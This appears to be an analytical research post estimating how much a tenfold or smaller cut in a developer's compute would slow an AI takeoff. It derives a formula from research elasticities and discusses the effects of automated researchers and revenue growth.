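Capability here means the effective compute a developer has accumulated, with each year's training counted at that year's software efficiency. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute a year for training, and a new algorithm doubles efficiency. Each later year of training then adds 200 units of capability, but the contribution from past training stays the same. If the developer then cuts its training compute tenfold, each year adds only 20 units.

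In August 2026, the AI Futures Project began explicitly simulating the leading developer's training run in its model, partly to estimate the effect of policies that reduce compute. The change makes takeoff somewhat slower even without a reduction in compute, because better algorithms now improve AI only after the developer has trained with them.

In simulations with a model modified in this way, a tenfold cut in compute slows takeoff by a factor of about six, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8. The baseline is a developer whose compute also stops growing but who keeps all its chips, so the factor measures only the effect of losing existing compute. If the cut comes two years before the Automated Coder, it slows progress by a factor of about five.

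A sixfold slowdown would stretch the frozen takeoff from 31.7 months to almost 16 years, though this figure is only an illustration because it combines two different models. The delay also depends on how much progress remains. By our arithmetic, a developer that lost nine tenths of its chips three months before finishing would finish about 15 months late.

### Where the factor comes from

A short formula explains most of this result. Let X be the factor by which compute is cut, and N the factor by which progress slows. We compare the two developers when their AI is equally capable, and assume that neither gets more chips.

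The cut affects software research in two ways. It reduces research output by a factor of X^ε, because fewer chips are available for research. The developer with fewer chips also needs better software to reach the same capability, and better software is harder to improve. If it has M times as much software efficiency, this slows further improvement by a factor of M^β. Together:

N = X^ε × M^β

To find M, we use the equation for capability growth. With training compute constant, capability eventually grows at the same rate as software. The developer with fewer chips has X times less training compute and grows N times more slowly, so the equation holds at the same capability only if M = X / N. It needs less than X times as much software because it spends longer at each stage and therefore accumulates more training. Substituting for M gives:

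N = X^((ε + β) / (1 + β))

The factor makes sense at the extremes. If β is very large, software hardly improves, and a tenfold cut makes progress ten times as slow. If β is close to zero, software gets no harder to improve as it gets better, so only the loss of research output matters and N is X^ε.

With ε at 0.5, β at 1 and X at 10, N is 10^0.75, or 5.6. N is the product of two factors. Research output falls 3.2-fold, and further improvement is 1.8 times as hard because the developer's software is already 1.8 times as efficient as the other developer's was at the same capability.

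A funding slump is more likely to reduce a developer's chips by half or three quarters. The table also shows the factor we calculated for these cases.

| Assumptions | Half the chips remain | A quarter remain | A tenth remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5, β near 0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| ε = 0.5, β = 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| ε = 0.5, β = 1 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| ε = 0.7, β = 0.65 (near the middle of METR's ranges) | 1.8 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
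| ε = 0.75, β = 1 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 7.5 |

The first row corresponds to Gan's equation, which leaves out rising difficulty. The interval from the simulations covers a wide range of assumptions. If ε is 0.5, a factor of 3.5 implies a β of about 0.1, and a factor of 8 implies a β of about 4. Most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of software progress, which nobody knows well. This rate probably matters so much because faster past progress from the same inputs would mean that software is easier to improve, and therefore that β is lower.

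The formula describes progress after it has adjusted to the cut. At first, capability grows a tenth as fast as before, because the developer adds a tenth as much training. Growth then recovers as better algorithms make each unit of training worth more, until it matches software's new, slower rate of growth. If software was improving tenfold a year before the cut and ε is 0.5, growth takes about four years to get nine tenths of the way to its new rate (our arithmetic, holding software growth constant after the cut). In the simulations, the factor stays between 5.2 and about 6 at median parameter values, whatever the capability level when the cut happens. The formula therefore seems to be an adequate approximation, at least within this model.

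### How well do the assumptions hold?

The estimate assumes that the developer cuts the compute for training, experiments and AI researchers by the same proportion. With constant elasticities, the best way to divide compute between these uses doesn't depend on the total, so a developer that already divided its compute in the best way would gain nothing by cutting one use more than another.

Moving compute from customers to research would help more. In Gan's calibration, half of a developer's compute goes to capability research. If the developer lost nine tenths of its chips and put all the rest into capability research, its compute for that research would fall fivefold instead of tenfold. With ε at 0.5 and β at 1, this would reduce the slowdown factor from 5.6 to 3.3 (our arithmetic). But the developer would have no chips left to serve customers or do safety research.

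The assumption of constant elasticity is shakier, because it requires every halving of compute to reduce research output by the same proportion. While people still do much of the research, a developer could cancel its least useful experiments first, so output might fall only slightly after a small cut but sharply after a large one. The AI Futures Model assumes that ten times as much compute for experiments currently raises research output about 2.5-fold, which puts ε at 0.4. With β at 1, the slowdown factor for a tenfold cut would then be 5.

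During takeoff, constant elasticity is a better approximation of the AI Futures Model, because experiments limit research so tightly that even unlimited coding labour can raise research output only about 15-fold. But even if the formula fits the model, real elasticities could still change during takeoff, and Cunningham and colleagues expect bottlenecks to change them.

The estimate is probably too low because the model treats all AI progress as a single training run that never restarts. Real developers sometimes start from scratch, for example because a new architecture can't build on the old model. A developer with a tenth of the chips would then take ten times as long to repeat the training. If takeoff requires several such restarts, a tenfold cut could slow it by more than a factor of six.

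### The AI researchers need chips too

Software-only acceleration, the usual reason for thinking that investment matters less after automation, means that progress can speed up without *growth* in compute. It does not imply that a developer could lose chips without slowing down.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the condition for acceleration is that α is larger than β. This condition doesn't depend on how many chips the developer has, but the number of chips does affect the speed of every step.

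In the previous section's most favourable case, a developer without new chips improved its software to the limit in about two years. With a tenth of the chips at the start, it could have run only a tenth as many AI researchers at each level of software. Progress would still have accelerated, but we calculate that reaching the limit would have taken about 20 years, assuming α is 1.

A cut in compute limits experiments whoever does the research, but once AI does it, the cut also reduces the number of researchers. By one rough estimate, a fivefold cut would slow software progress by a factor of about 2 while people do the research, and 3.5 once AI does it all. The estimate uses a compute elasticity of about 0.5 for human research. Full automation adds 0.25 because the developer can also run fewer AI researchers. The addition is small because the remaining researchers are as fast and capable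 as before, and losing some parallel researchers does less damage than slowing all of them down. The total of 0.75 implies a slowdown by a factor of 3.3. This is rounded up to 3.5 on the grounds that experiments will probably matter more after automation.

With ε at 0.75, the slowdown factor for a tenfold cut rises from 5.6 to 7.5 (last row of the table). Slower compute growth also delays takeoff more. In Gan's calibration, again with an undisturbed takeoff of 18 months, halving compute growth at the threshold would lengthen takeoff to 24.4 months instead of 22.5, and a freeze would lengthen it to 43.4 instead of 31.7 (our arithmetic). Even then, a late slowdown in growth delays takeoff far less than losing most existing chips.

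Automated researchers might reduce the damage by using chips more carefully. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers, who thought abundant AI labour could probably extract much more insight from limited compute. AI could design better experiments, run them at smaller scales, catch subtle bugs and stop unpromising runs early. It could also concentrate on improvements that don't need large experiments, such as better software around an existing model. The interviewees guessed that progress in this scenario might be between two and 20 times as fast as today, though they stressed their uncertainty.

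These savings are a good reason to expect a lower compute elasticity for experiments than today's research suggests. But the interviews concern a scenario with abundant AI labour, and a developer that has lost most of its chips has much less AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues list the compute that runs AI researchers as a separate possible bottleneck. If better models are of little use in research without more compute to run them, slow growth in that compute weakens the feedback loop.

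Whitfill and Wu found conflicting evidence on whether labour can replace experiments, but this question matters less for a cut than for a freeze. After a freeze, better software can still supply more AI researchers, and progress depends on whether they can make up for the missing experiments. After a proportional tenfold cut, the developer at first has a tenth of the AI researchers and a tenth of the experiments. If doubling both inputs doubles research output, this reduces output tenfold, whether the inputs are substitutes or complements. The loss would be smaller if AI researchers were duplicating each other's work, because some of the researchers lost would have been adding little.

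### Customers instead of investors

Outside investment could still become less important if customers pay for the chips. The AI Futures Project found that the leading developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a gain of that size takes about a year at the current pace. If a compute slowdown halved the rate of progress, we calculate that revenue would still grow about threefold a year on this trend. A developer with that much new revenue could soon pay for many more chips without investors.

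We wouldn't rely on the trend for long. The project expects revenue to grow more slowly than it has so far, and its fit leaves out profit margins and the share of compute that serves customers. Like investors' money, revenue also takes time to turn into working chips, so it would help more in a takeoff of several years than in one of 18 months. It protects a developer that has already lost chips even less, because the remaining chips can serve fewer customers and the developer also needs them for research.
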